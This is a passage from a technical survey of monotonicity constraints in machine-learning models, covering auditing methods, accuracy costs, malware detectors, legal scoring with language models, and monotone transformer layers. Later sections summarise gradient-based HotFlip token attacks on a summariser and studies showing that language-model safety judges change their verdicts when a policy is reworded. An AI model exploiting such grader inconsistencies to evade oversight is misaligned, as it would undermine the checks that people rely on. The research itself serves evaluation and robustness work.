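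The limit also holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases. An audit of Florida records is weak evidence about a county where suspects have longer records. Even when the populations match, an average can hide a small group that the model always ranks wrongly. Suppose one pair in 2,000 compares reckless people at harm 2 and harm 3, and the model reverses every such pair. An audit of 1,560 random pairs would have a 46% chance of including none of them. An auditor who checked all 64 neighbouring comparisons in the culpability example would be certain to find the fault.

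### Searching for violations

In random testing, most queries go to cases that the model handles correctly. A guided search uses earlier results to choose the next case. Fluri and colleagues compared the two on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns should not change the program's evaluation of who is winning, which runs from −1 to 1. Random search found differences above 0.75 in 0.01% of positions. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the positions that have produced the largest differences, found them in 0.08% to 0.2% over three runs. But it found fewer differences above 0.05 (about 9% of positions, compared with 15%) because it was searching for the worst failures.

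Knowing the model's internals can make the search even more effective. Fluri and colleagues also tested a model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether a state violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact rarely changed the prediction, but when they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation".

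An auditor without access to the internals can build an imitation and search that instead. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, call this verification-based testing:

1. Query the model on a set of mostly random cases and record its answers.
2. Train a decision tree to reproduce those answers.
3. Translate the tree into logical formulas and have a solver look for a pair of cases that the tree ranks the wrong way.
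4. Vary the pair to get more candidates, for example by forbidding the values already used or by sending a case down a different branch.
5. Try the candidates on the real model. If one is a genuine violation, stop. If none is, add the model's answers to the tree's training data and repeat from step 2.

Their example is a decision tree for loans. If an applicant's employment contract has a duration of less than 10, the tree grants a high loan for an income of at least $30,000 and no loan otherwise. If the duration is 10 or more, it grants a high loan for an income of at least $50,000 and a medium loan otherwise. The tree classifies all five training cases correctly, and in those cases a longer contract never goes with a smaller loan. But the solver finds that someone earning $30,000 gets a high loan with a contract of 9 and only a medium loan with a contract of 10.

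Sharma and Wehrheim trained models with nine algorithms on ten data sets and allowed each testing method about 1,000 pairs per model. Property-based testing generates random inputs for a rule that the user has written down. Adaptive random testing picks each new pair to be as different as possible from the pairs already tried. The table shows in how many models each method found a violation:

| Type of model | Verification-based | Adaptive random | Property-based |
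|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (10) | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest (10) | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Naive Bayes (10) | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| LightGBM with orderings imposed (10) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All nine types (90) | 68 | 58 | 42 |

LightGBM, a program for building boosted trees, should prevent violations of an ordering when the user asks it to, yet Sharma and Wehrheim found a few in two of its ten models. They do not identify the cause. A proof that a design preserves an ordering does not rule out errors in the software that implements it, so even a model with a built-in ordering is worth auditing.

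Relying on an imitation of the model can also make verification-based testing miss violations. For nine of the 90 models, at least one of the simpler methods found a violation that it missed. All nine came from two data sets on which the models predicted badly, and Sharma and Wehrheim think that the tree generalised differently from the models it was imitating. In seven models the first tree had no violations, so the search ended without trying any pairs on the real model.

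*MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021) describes a later tool from the same group that lets users write their own rules, each as an assumption about the inputs and a requirement on the outputs. A rule for felonies and misdemeanours would be simple to write. The user would assume that two people differ only in that one has a felony where the other has a misdemeanour, and require that the first not get the lower score. The tool can use a neural network instead of a tree as the imitation. It accepts only rules that don't involve chance, so it does not directly suit a model whose answers vary at random.

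A guided search does not measure how common violations are, because it looks for them instead of sampling pairs at random. For the same reason, a search that finds none does not give a figure like the 0.19%. An auditor who wants both the violation rate and the worst cases has to run both random tests and a guided search.

### How many queries does the problem require?

Computer scientists have studied the limits of such testing for the simplest kind of model, which has n yes-or-no inputs, and so 2ⁿ possible cases, and gives each case a yes-or-no label. A model is ε-far from monotone if at least a fraction ε of those labels would have to change to make it obey the ordering. A tester must accept a monotone model, and reject an ε-far one, with a probability of at least two thirds. It may give either answer about a model that breaks the ordering but is not ε-far. With 20 inputs and ε = 1%, such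 a model can have more than 10,000 labels that need changing.

*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the problem. The first tester, from 1998, compares random pairs that differ in one input, as in the audit above. If a model is ε-far, at least a share ε/n of these pairs are violations, so the tester needs a number of queries proportional to n/ε. With n = 100 inputs and ε = 1%, that is something like 10,000 queries, for a model with about 10³⁰ possible cases.

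If an audit finds no violations in 1,560 random pairs of this kind, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.19% of all such pairs are violations. Because of the same fact, up to 19% of the labels might still need to change in a model with 100 inputs.

The best tester now available, from 2018, needs about √n/ε² queries for a model with n inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. When n is very large, that is fewer than the older, simpler method needs. For 100 inputs and ε = 1%, however, the formula gives 100,000 queries, and the older method is likely to need fewer.

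Chen and colleagues proved that any tester needs close to √n queries for a fixed ε, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The previous lower bound for such testers was about the cube root of n. Their proof uses two families of models that are hard to tell apart, both of which divide the cases into a huge number of small regions. In the first family, every case in a region gets the same label, and the model is monotone. In the second, the label depends on one secret input, which counts in the right direction in about half the regions and in the wrong direction in the rest. To tell the families apart, a tester must query two cases in the same region that differ in the secret input. But changing many more than √n inputs at once usually leads out of the region, so each query can rule out only about √n of the n candidates, and the tester needs about √n queries. Most of the proof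 is devoted to showing that no sequence of queries can avoid this limit.

An auditor who cannot query the model and has only a file of past decisions needs far more cases. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Sample-Based Testing and Learning of k-Monotone Functions* (Black, 2023) shows that the number of random cases required grows exponentially with √n/ε, up to a ceiling that is exponential in n. So many are needed because random cases are almost never close enough together to compare. Cole and Williamson had the same problem with the German loan records, where few people had a comparable peer.

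Black found that the task is harder still for a tester that must never reject a monotone model. Such a tester can reject only when the records contain a violation, and the number of records it needs is exponential in n itself, however large ε is. A lawyer who wants to show a judge two real people whom the model ranked the wrong way needs this stronger kind of evidence. A right to query the model would therefore help a defendant much more than a right to see its past decisions.

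These results treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, including combinations that no real person has. A court cares about the people who come before it, so the bounds describe how hard testing is in principle, not how large a particular audit needs to be.

### What an audit can do that a guarantee cannot

Outsiders such as journalists, regulators and defence lawyers can audit a model without the vendor's weights, training data or cooperation, as long as they can submit cases. The audit can also cover the whole system, including any program that turns a police report into a harm level, because the auditor can alter the report and see how the final score changes. The result applies only to the version tested, so the auditor has to repeat the audit when the vendor updates the model.

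A violation can also mean that the assumed ordering was wrong. Fluri and colleagues reason that if an ordering holds for the correct answers, a reversal proves that at least one of the model's two answers is incorrect, though not which one. This argument fails if the ordering is in doubt. They noticed this risk in their own test. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect will reoffend, but after some number of crimes, one more might make reoffending less likely. Fluri and colleagues instead asked whether the suspect deserves bail, because they thought a worse record could not strengthen the case for it.

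Libert and colleagues' upgrade scenario shows how an assumed ordering can be wrong. Recommending the upgrade may help the elderly customer at a low price but does harm at a high one. An auditor who assumed that a bigger sale always strengthens the case for a recommendation would have recorded most of the nine models as violating the ordering, but the transcripts would have shown that the models' reasoning was better than the auditor's assumption. If engineers had built that ordering into a model, it would have kept recommending the upgrade even when it cost half the customer's pension, and they would have seen no reversal that could reveal the mistake.

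## What does the constraint cost, and what does it gain?

Suppose a court trains a model on 120 jury verdicts on reckless people. A hundred of these people did harm of degree 2, and 60% of them were found guilty. The other 20 did harm of degree 3, and 40% of them were found guilty. A model without a monotonicity constraint predicts "guilty" at harm 2 and "not guilty" at harm 3. It makes 48 errors, 40 at harm 2 and 8 at harm 3.

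A monotone model cannot rank the two groups that way. If it minimises squared error, it pools them and gives everyone the overall rate, 68 out of 120, or 56.7%, so it predicts "guilty" for all 120 people. It is still wrong about 40 people at harm 2, but it is now wrong about 12 at harm 3 instead of 8, so the total number of errors rises from 48 to 52.

Pooling two groups of sizes n₁ and n₂ adds this much squared error:

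n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (gap between their rates)²

Here the constraint adds 0.67 to an error of 28.8. Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap would remove three quarters of the added error. The first factor is always less than the number of cases in the smaller group, so a reversal among a few rare cases adds little to the total error, however wide the gap. If the verdicts already follow the ordering, the model has nothing to pool and the constraint adds no error.

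Whether the four extra errors are a real loss depends on why juries convicted so few people at harm 3. Suppose the true conviction rate is 60% at both levels. In 20 cases, chance would produce 8 or fewer convictions about 6% of the time, and a model with many small groups will probably have a few where this happens. On 120 new cases, the constrained model should then make about 48 errors and the free one about 52, so the constraint would prevent about as many errors as it first seemed to add.

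The 40% might instead come from jurors who are more lenient when the harm is graver. If unbiased jurors would have convicted 60% at harm 3, the constrained model matches their verdicts more often than the unconstrained one. A test on further verdicts from the same biased jurors will still show four extra errors. Wang and Gupta acknowledge that a constraint imposed for ethical reasons may lower test accuracy when the training and test data share a bias, so a measured loss can be a sign that the constraint is correcting that bias.

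### What the tests found

Many tests measure AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the court's example, pooling lowers the AUC from 0.56 to 0.5 because the model now gives everyone the same score.

The table compares additive models with and without the constraint. (Chen and Ye's constrained model also lets the counts of late payments interact.)

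| Study | Task | Inputs | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Gupta | Passing the bar exam | 2 | Accuracy | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Wang and Gupta | Credit card default | 2 | Accuracy | 81.55% | 81.60% |
| Wang and Gupta | Credit card default | 24 | Accuracy | 82.02% | 80.86% |
| Wang and Gupta | School funding | 2 | AUC | 0.517 | 0.518 |
| Wang and Gupta | School funding | 28 | AUC | 0.746 | 0.746 |
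| Chen and Zhang | Reoffending (COMPAS records) | 6 | AUC | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Chen and Zhang | Passing the bar exam | 9 | AUC | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Chen and Zhang | Death after lung surgery | 16 | AUC | 0.648 | 0.662 |
| Chen and Zhang | Repaying a credit line | 23 | AUC | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Chen and Ye | Financial distress | 10 | AUC | 0.798 | 0.802 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much. The gain in Wang and Gupta's bar exam test is about 4 of some 5,400 students. The one noticeable loss is in the credit test with 24 inputs, where Wang and Gupta constrained six repayment records so that paying earlier could never hurt. Accuracy on the training data barely changed (from 82.44% to 82.35%), so they attributed the lower test accuracy to "the randomness of the sample".

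Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap than it looks. The test set held about 6,000 people, and the constrained model was wrong about 70 more of them. If each model had been tested on its own random 6,000, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. But if both were tested on the same people, as the description suggests, most of the chance variation cancels out, because hard cases are hard for both models. Chance could then plausibly explain the gap only if the models disagreed about more than a fifth of the people, which would mean they shared fewer than half of their mistakes. That is unlikely for two models of the same form trained on the same records.

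Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, ran a second test on the same 30,000 Taiwanese card holders, constraining nine inputs in boosted trees from three popular programs. The models lost 0.8%, 1.2% and 1.2% of their AUC, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. The intervals come from resampling the test cases, so they leave out variation due to the choice of training sample. Still, two kinds of model have now lost accuracy on these records, and the most likely explanation is that the orderings do reduce it.

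### When the price is high

Koklev repeated the comparison on four other datasets. As a check, Koklev also trained one of the three programs with every constraint reversed, so that, for example, a better credit rating could only raise the predicted risk.

| Records | Training cases | Constrained inputs | AUC lost | AUC lost, directions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0–0.1% | 9.7% |
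| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1–0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese card holders | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8–1.2% | 5.6% |
| Polish companies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0–2.9% | about 4% |
| German loans | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5–1.1% | 2.5% |

The constraint barely reduced predictive performance on the two largest data sets and reduced it most for the Polish companies, where Koklev constrained 41 financial ratios. Koklev suggests that the number of constrained inputs relative to the number of cases may matter more than data set size alone. The German loans are weak evidence against this. They had about one constrained input for every 175 training cases, almost the same as the Polish companies, yet the measured loss in performance was much smaller. But with only 300 test cases, none of the German results differs reliably from zero.

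For the Polish companies, the small drop in AUC also understates how much worse the predictions became. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, got about 13% worse. A bank that only ranks companies might accept the drop in AUC, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probabilities would have more reason to worry.

These losses are small partly because Koklev started from economic reasoning, checked each direction against the training data and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. This makes sense for a predictive ordering, but someone who imposes an ordering because it is right can't drop it when the data look unfavourable. The last column of the table is a rough guide to the losses when an ordering contradicts the records outright, which range from 2.5% to 21.2%.

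Imposing a normative ordering does not always reduce predictive performance. Wang and Gupta constrained a school funding model to favour poorer schools and projects that reached more pupils, and its AUC did not change. This is probably because the two inputs predicted very little. A model with only those two had an AUC of 0.517, close to guessing, so limiting how the 28-input model could use them had little effect. An ordering on an input that provided most of the model's predictive power would be a harder test.

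### Why "no cost" can mean little

Some of the tests in the first table could hardly have detected a loss of accuracy from the constraint. In Chen and Zhang's surgery test, 16 of 117 patients died. The additive models with and without the constraint each predicted 8 deaths, all among patients who survived, so even the unconstrained model identified none of the patients who died. In their bar exam test, predicting a pass for everybody would have been wrong 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the unconstrained additive model and 8.8% for the constrained one.

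The free models were also simple. Chen and Zhang built each curve from a network with two hidden units, which can produce few of the dips that a constraint would remove. A fair test would compare the constrained model with the best free model that anyone could train on the same data.

Papers that propose new monotone networks often don't compare them with unconstrained networks of the same kind either. Krasnov and colleagues list the accuracy of many designs on a shared set of benchmarks, but they include no such network. The list can still show which monotone design predicts best, and the choice matters. On the COMPAS benchmark, accuracy ranges from 66.3% for an ensemble of lattices to 69.6% for their own network, a wider gap than most estimates of the accuracy lost by imposing the ordering.

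Runje and Shankaranarayana report 67.3% on that benchmark for a plain network with non-negative weights and 69.2% for a network with their mixed activations, which has a tenth as many parameters. *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) also finds that plain positive-weight networks are inadequate on most data sets, while min-max networks and their smoother successors do well. An engineer who finds lower accuracy under the constraint should therefore try another monotone design before blaming the ordering.

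Nearly all of this evidence comes from small tables. The COMPAS benchmark constrains four of its 13 inputs, and the loan benchmark constrains five of its 28. The largest benchmark, where the task is to predict feedback on blog posts, has 276 inputs but constrains only eight. These results are a reasonable guide for a credit score or a short bail form, but a much weaker one for a model that has to read a whole case file.

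### The cost in size

Even when a monotone network can represent the right function, it may need to be much larger than an ordinary one. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) proves this for threshold networks, in which each unit outputs 1 if its weighted sum is high enough and 0 otherwise. For some monotone functions, a network without negative weights needs exponentially more units than one with them. This holds even if the network only has to approximate the function with an error below a fixed limit smaller than one half.

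The proof borrows from the theory of Boolean circuits, which combine yes-or-no values with AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit with only AND and OR gates is monotone, because switching an input from "no" to "yes" can never switch the output back. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some monotone functions have a small circuit with NOT gates, but every circuit without NOT gates that computes them is exponentially large.
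2. A small circuit with NOT gates converts into a small ordinary network.
3. A small monotone network would convert into a small circuit without NOT gates.
4. No such circuit exists, so the monotone network must be huge.

NOT gates can help compute an answer that never reverses, because a useful intermediate step can reverse even when the final answer does not. For example, a circuit can check whether someone has at least eight past offences by counting them in binary. The last binary digit changes from 1 back to 0 as the count goes from 1 to 2, although the final answer never goes from yes to no as offences accumulate. This question also has a small circuit without NOT gates, but the theorem shows that some questions have small circuits only with them.

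The theorem concerns worst cases with many inputs, and nothing similar appears in the benchmarks. Runje and Shankaranarayana's loan model had 177 parameters and did slightly better than a certified network with 8,502. The ordering itself doesn't require a huge network, because an ordinary network trained with a penalty can keep its negative weights and stay small. But someone then has to prove that the network obeys the ordering, and that proof may take exponential time. So for the hardest functions, the choice may be between a huge network that needs no proof and a small one that nobody can certify.

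### Less noise, and smaller gaps between groups

If the true relationship is monotone, the constraint rules out many wrong answers before training starts. Krasnov and colleagues tested this on invented functions that rise with every input. With four inputs, the median squared error over 21 trials was 105.12 for an unconstrained Kolmogorov–Arnold network and 0.01 for their monotone version. With six inputs, the medians were 16,063 and 0.05. Errors that large show the unconstrained network failed altogether, so the comparison exaggerates how much the constraint would improve on a well-tuned ordinary model.

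The constraint has a slight effect on real data. Of Wang and Gupta's four models, boosted trees fitted the bar exam training data best (95.04%) but did worst on new students (94.80%). The constrained additive model did the reverse, with 94.90% on the training data and 94.97% on new students. We would expect this if the constraint removed noise, though the differences again come from only a handful of students. For 299 heart failure patients, Chen and Ye's constraint raised the AUC from 0.898 to 0.906.

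Wang and Gupta also found that the constraint could narrow gaps between groups. In the school funding test, they sorted schools into four levels of poverty and measured how far any richer group's rate of positive predictions exceeded a poorer group's. The constraint cut the largest excess from 0.70 percentage points to 0.02 with two inputs, and from 0.75 to 0.26 with 28 inputs. All these gaps are small, partly because only 5.9% of the projects counted as "exciting".

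### When the data change

A built-in ordering still holds when the population changes, but there is little evidence that the predictions also hold up better. Koklev trained models on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested them on loans from 2017 and 2018. If monotone models held up better over time, they should have outperformed the unconstrained models on the later loans, but the two matched to within about 0.1% of AUC.

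Malware detection is a harder test, because both malicious and legitimate software keep changing. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested detectors of malicious Android apps over 30 months, after an initial year of training and six months of validation, updating them each month with 400 newly labelled apps. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malicious apps caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

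A standard neural network's F1 declined more slowly when its weights were constrained to be non-negative. But this monotone version's F1 averaged only 13.1, against 37.5 for the unconstrained version, so it had much less room to fall. For Herzog and colleagues' best design, the two versions declined at almost the same rate (−0.80 and −0.82 on their measure of trend). There is little evidence so far that monotonicity guarantees stable accuracy as well as a stable ordering.

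### Scores that are harder to game

The malware results give much clearer evidence on deliberate manipulation. Many detectors score an app by adding up the evidence for and against it from a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker can therefore pad a malicious app with harmless-looking content until the favourable evidence outweighs the rest. This padding doesn't work if adding a feature can never lower the app's malware score.

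Herzog and colleagues' detector turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. Adding a feature can raise these maxima but never lower them. A final layer with non-negative weights then turns the maxima into a score. In the table, the attacker knows the detector's internals and modifies every malicious app, while the monthly updates continue.

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1, no attack | Ordinary F1, under attack | Monotone F1, attack or no attack |
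|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 0.0 | 23.6 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 9.1 | 23.9 |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 17.4 | 13.1 |
| Largest value per position | 48.1 | 36.7 | 38.4 |

No attack enabled a detected app to evade the monotone versions, but the constraint greatly reduced their performance. The monotone boosted trees come from Incer and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that the detection rate fell by about 13% and regarded this as the tradeoff for security. In Herzog and colleagues' test, the same approach reduced F1 by 37%, and constraining the standard network reduced it by 65%. The constrained network performed worse than the ordinary version did under attack.

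For the best design, whether the constraint helps depends on how many attackers modify their apps to avoid detection. The unconstrained version leads by 9.7 points when none do and trails by 1.7 when all do. It trails by about 8 points if the attackers also avoid the cases that human analysts are likely to check. Herzog and colleagues don't report what happens when only some attackers adapt, which is probably the usual situation.

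Constraining only part of a network can be worse than not constraining it at all. Making only the last layer of the standard network non-negative lowered F1 from 37.5 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because earlier layers could cancel the evidence before it reached the last one.

Much of the cost came from the detectors' limited feature list. With the usual 10,000 features, 32% of the malicious apps were matched by some harmless app that had every listed feature the malicious app had, so a monotone detector had to score the harmless app at least as high. When the detector could use every feature, the share fell to 3%. This is the same conflict between data and ordering as in the court's example, and here better inputs removed most of it.

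*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that, if the features are suitably processed, any detector that resists such attacks can be rewritten as a monotone one without losing performance. In principle, then, requiring monotonicity sacrifices no more performance than requiring robustness already does, but finding the right features is difficult.

A culpability model could get only part of this protection. The malware detectors let no feature count in an app's favour, but a court wants duress to lower the culpability score. A defendant could therefore still gain by inventing a threat, and monotonicity does not protect against false inputs. It can, however, prevent the model from giving a defendant a lower score for actually doing something worse.

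### The borrower who waits

Chen and Ye's credit model offered such a reward: a borrower with three late payments could lower the predicted risk by leaving the most recent one unpaid for another month. They explain how this can happen with an invented example that has two kinds of late payment:

| Late payments | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| One of 30–59 days | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One of 60 days or more | 0.30 | 0.30 |
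| One of each | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Two of 60 days or more | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If nobody in the training data has one payment of each kind, the additive model fits every case perfectly. It adds 0.20 and 0.30 to predict a risk of 0.50 for the missing combination. A borrower with one payment of each kind can then lower the predicted risk to 0.40 by letting the shorter delay get longer.

More data may never correct this. Chen and Ye point out that borrowers who learn about the loophole will avoid the badly scored combination, so the lender will see even fewer of the cases that would reveal the mistake. The model can stay accurate for the people it sees while encouraging them to pay late. They argue this from the scores and do not show that real borrowers behave this way, but a lender has little reason to take the risk. In their test, requiring longer delays to count for more removed this incentive,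 and the AUC was 80.2%, compared with 80.0% without the constraint.

The constraint removes the reward for doing worse, but it doesn't necessarily reward doing better. When the court's model pools the two groups of reckless people, those who do graver harm get the same score as those who do less. If the score is meant to deter, the court needs a strict ordering with a minimum step between levels. Whenever the verdicts follow the opposite order, requiring that step reduces accuracy more than allowing a tie.

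## Can the ordering be built into a model that reads text?

Every guarantee described so far needs an input for harm that can rise while the other inputs stay the same, and a police report has no such input. A language model receives the report as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which stands for harm on its own. Adding words doesn't reliably add harm. "He broke her arm, or so she thought until the X-ray showed only a bruise" is longer than "He broke her arm" but describes a milder injury.

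An engineer could count words and require that the score never fall as "killed" appears more often. The constructions described earlier would guarantee this, but "nobody was killed" would then raise the score as much as "somebody was killed". To impose the ordering people care about, the engineer has to convert the text into numbers that measure harm, or find such numbers inside the language model.

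### Extracting the facts first

In a two-stage design, a language model fills in a short form with the levels of harm, intent and duress, and a monotone model, called the head, computes the score from the form. The head could be the small network with non-negative weights from earlier, which gives a reckless person a score of 0.53 for harm of degree 2 and 0.77 for degree 3.

Take two invented police reports that differ only in the injury. In both, a driver who is texting runs a red light and hits a cyclist. In the first, the cyclist breaks a leg, which is harm of degree 2, and the driver scores 0.53. In the second, a hospital sends the cyclist home and only later discovers a severe brain injury, which is harm of degree 3. The second driver's score depends on what the language model writes on the form:

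| Form for the second report | Score | Compared with 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm 3, reckless, no duress (correct) | 0.77 | Higher |
| Harm 1, reckless, no duress | 0.29 | Lower |
| Harm 3, accident, no duress | 0.45 | Lower |
| Harm 3, reckless, duress | 0.45 | Lower |

The head follows the ordering in every row, but the whole system breaks it in three. In the last two rows, the language model grades the harm correctly, but the violation occurs because changing the injury also changed the reading of intent or duress, so all else was no longer equal.

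Fairly accurate extraction can still produce many violations. Suppose the language model grades harm and intent correctly 90% of the time and otherwise errs by one step, too high or too low equally often. (It can't grade the worst harm too high, so it gets that grade right 95% of the time.) Suppose it also wrongly finds duress in 5% of reports. If its errors in the two reports are independent, the driver who did more harm gets the lower score 5.3% of the time. More than three quarters of these reversals happen because the model finds duress in the second report only.

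In practice the errors won't be independent, because the two reports are almost identical. Misjudging the driver's intent in the same way both times would not reverse the ordering, but a model that tends to judge intent more leniently when the outcome is terrible would reverse it more than 5.3% of the time.

The form also limits what the guarantee covers. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on psychological theories in which blame depends on causation, mental state, control and mitigating circumstances. In one of these theories, blame for unintended harm depends on whether the person had a duty to prevent the outcome and was able to. If the form has no lines for duty and ability, a nurse who ignored an alarm and a visitor who could not have known what it meant may get the same entries.

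More detailed grades are not always better. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) rates the severity of language models' factual errors on a nine-level scale, but only six levels could be reliably distinguished in a pilot study with human ratings. If a form asks for finer grades of harm than people can reliably tell apart, the head will treat some of the noise in the ratings as a difference in harm.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, a working system of this kind for Chinese criminal law. One language model plays the prosecutor and another the defence. Each lists the facts it finds, such as conduct, mental state, harm and exceptions, and links each fact to the passage that supports it. A solver then checks which statutes apply under formal rules and works out the penalty range. If the two lists conflict, the solver identifies the conflicting facts and the system goes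 back to the text.

A defendant could challenge an entry such as "harm: 3", with its supporting passage, much more easily than an unexplained score of 0.77. But a solver only applies the rules it has, so LexGuard's sentences for graver harm will be at least as severe only if those rules make them so. One measure that Chen and colleagues use counts how often the output changes after a legally important fact changes, so a lighter sentence for graver harm would count as a success rather than a violation.

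The second stage can also be an explicit formula. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) takes a legal starting point, derives a baseline sentence and adjusts it for features of the conviction, keeping the result within statutory limits. An auditor could check the direction of each adjustment by reading the formula. Because of the limits, two crimes whose calculated sentences both exceed the maximum would receive the same sentence.

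Replacing the language model can change the ranking of cases even if the head stays the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that some items swap ranks when a new model replaces the old one in a grading task. If the old model graded two reports 2 and 3, and the new model grades them 3 and 2, no rescaling of the grades can restore the old order.

### Monotone layers inside a language model

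*Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (Cooper, Nadali and colleagues, 2026) instead builds an ordering into part of the language model. The model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, which represents each word as a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. It alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, so that "not" can change the meaning of "injured". Feed-forward layers then process each word's hidden state separately.

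Cooper and colleagues define an ordering on hidden states using a fixed matrix A, each row of which is a direction that should correspond to some meaning, such as severity. Multiplying a hidden state h by A gives a short list of coordinates, Ah, one for each direction. One way to find a direction is to collect pairs of prompts in a known order, such as a warning about side effects and a warning about *severe* side effects. A linear model, called a probe, learns to distinguish the stronger prompts from the weaker ones, and its weights become a row of A. Directions can also come from existing classifiers.

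Each feed-forward layer then computes

F(h) = h + A⁺g(Ah),

where g is a small network with non-negative weights and activations that never fall. A⁺ is a matrix that converts the output of g back into the format of the hidden state, chosen so that AA⁺ is the identity matrix. The proof that the layer preserves the ordering is short:

1. Multiplying the formula by A gives AF(h) = Ah + g(Ah).
2. Let h′ be another hidden state that is at least as high as h in every direction, so Ah ≤ Ah′.
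3. Since g is monotone, g(Ah) ≤ g(Ah′).
4. Adding the two inequalities gives AF(h) ≤ AF(h′).

For example, suppose two hidden states have severities of 2 and 3 and are otherwise equal. If the layer adds 0.4 to the first severity, it must add at least 0.4 to the second, so the severities become 2.4 and at least 3.4.

Cooper and colleagues leave attention unconstrained because a few words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "The blow killed him" describes more harm than "The blow would have killed him without his helmet", so the model must be able to lower the severity when it reaches the last three words. They compare the design to a logical circuit that allows NOT only at its inputs. Attention can reverse a meaning in response to a word such as "without", but the feed-forward layer that follows cannot undo the result by cancelling one feature against another.

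The same freedom means the model as a whole has no guaranteed ordering. If attention gives the graver report a severity of 1.5 and the milder one 2, the next feed-forward layer will preserve the wrong order. Normalisation, a step that rescales hidden states, can also reverse a pair. If it divides a severity of 3 by 5 and a severity of 2 by 2.5, the results are 0.6 and 0.8. Cooper and colleagues state that their definition covers only the feed-forward layers.

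They tested the design on T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained two versions to summarise text, one with the constraint and one without, then tested both on news articles. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference summary. The attack, HotFlip, uses the model's gradients to choose up to five tokens in an article and replace them with ones that should increase the model's loss the most. It succeeds if the loss rises by more than 10%.

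| Version of T5-small | ROUGE-L (200 articles) | Successful attacks (100 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 26.6 | 69% |
| Further training, no constraint | 25.0 | 63% |
| Further training, monotone layers | 24.2 | 19% |

The constraint therefore reduced ROUGE-L by 0.8 points, and the 95% intervals of the two trained versions overlap. The fall in successful attacks is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that the monotone model is more robust in general. Cooper and colleagues suggest that some units in g saturate, which weakens the gradients that HotFlip relies on. If so, an attack that doesn't use gradients might still find damaging changes. They also tried adding the same disruptive tokens to the start of every article, but this raised the loss by less than 1% in all three versions, so it can't show whether the monotone model is more robust.

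The abstract mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. But both attacks in the experiments only made summaries worse, and neither tried to elicit harmful content. The experiments involved no moral judgement, and Cooper and colleagues do not name the directions they used for A or test whether a more severe text led to a different output. The design shows that a small language model can work with monotone parts, but an engineer wanting a culpability score from it would still have to show that attention puts the severities in the right order.

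### Do language-model graders follow orderings?

Many developers ask a language model for a verdict directly, without using the form. These models, called graders or judges, classify a text or an AI agent's behaviour as harmful or not, and their scores can be used as rewards to train other models. The bail test was a simple case, because the model received only a few listed facts about each suspect.

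*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tests an ordering on the safety policy that a grader applies. Behaviour judged safe under a strict policy should not be judged unsafe under a more lenient one. Five models each judged 200 records of AI agents' behaviour under both versions of the policy. Their verdicts differed between the two versions in 516 cases, and 515 of those changed from unsafe to safe under the lenient version.

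The graders were much less reliable when the wording of the policy changed but its meaning did not. Moving the exceptions from the middle of the policy to the beginning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occur when a model judges the same record twice. The largest model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such excess, but about 6% of its verdicts changed when it judged the same record twice under the same policy. Weng and colleagues' test also used policies that differed explicitly, with "should avoid" in place of "must not", whereas a police report rarely states the degree of harm so clearly.

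*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler test. A grader scores how well a passage supports a claim, then how well it supports a slightly stronger one, such as "will help" instead of "may help". The stronger claim should score lower. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each judged 198 pairs. With an ordinary prompt, they failed on 47.2% of the comparisons, while a program that counted shared words failed on 32.8%. Telling the models to judge whether the evidence justified the strength of the claim cut the models' failure rate to 24.5%.

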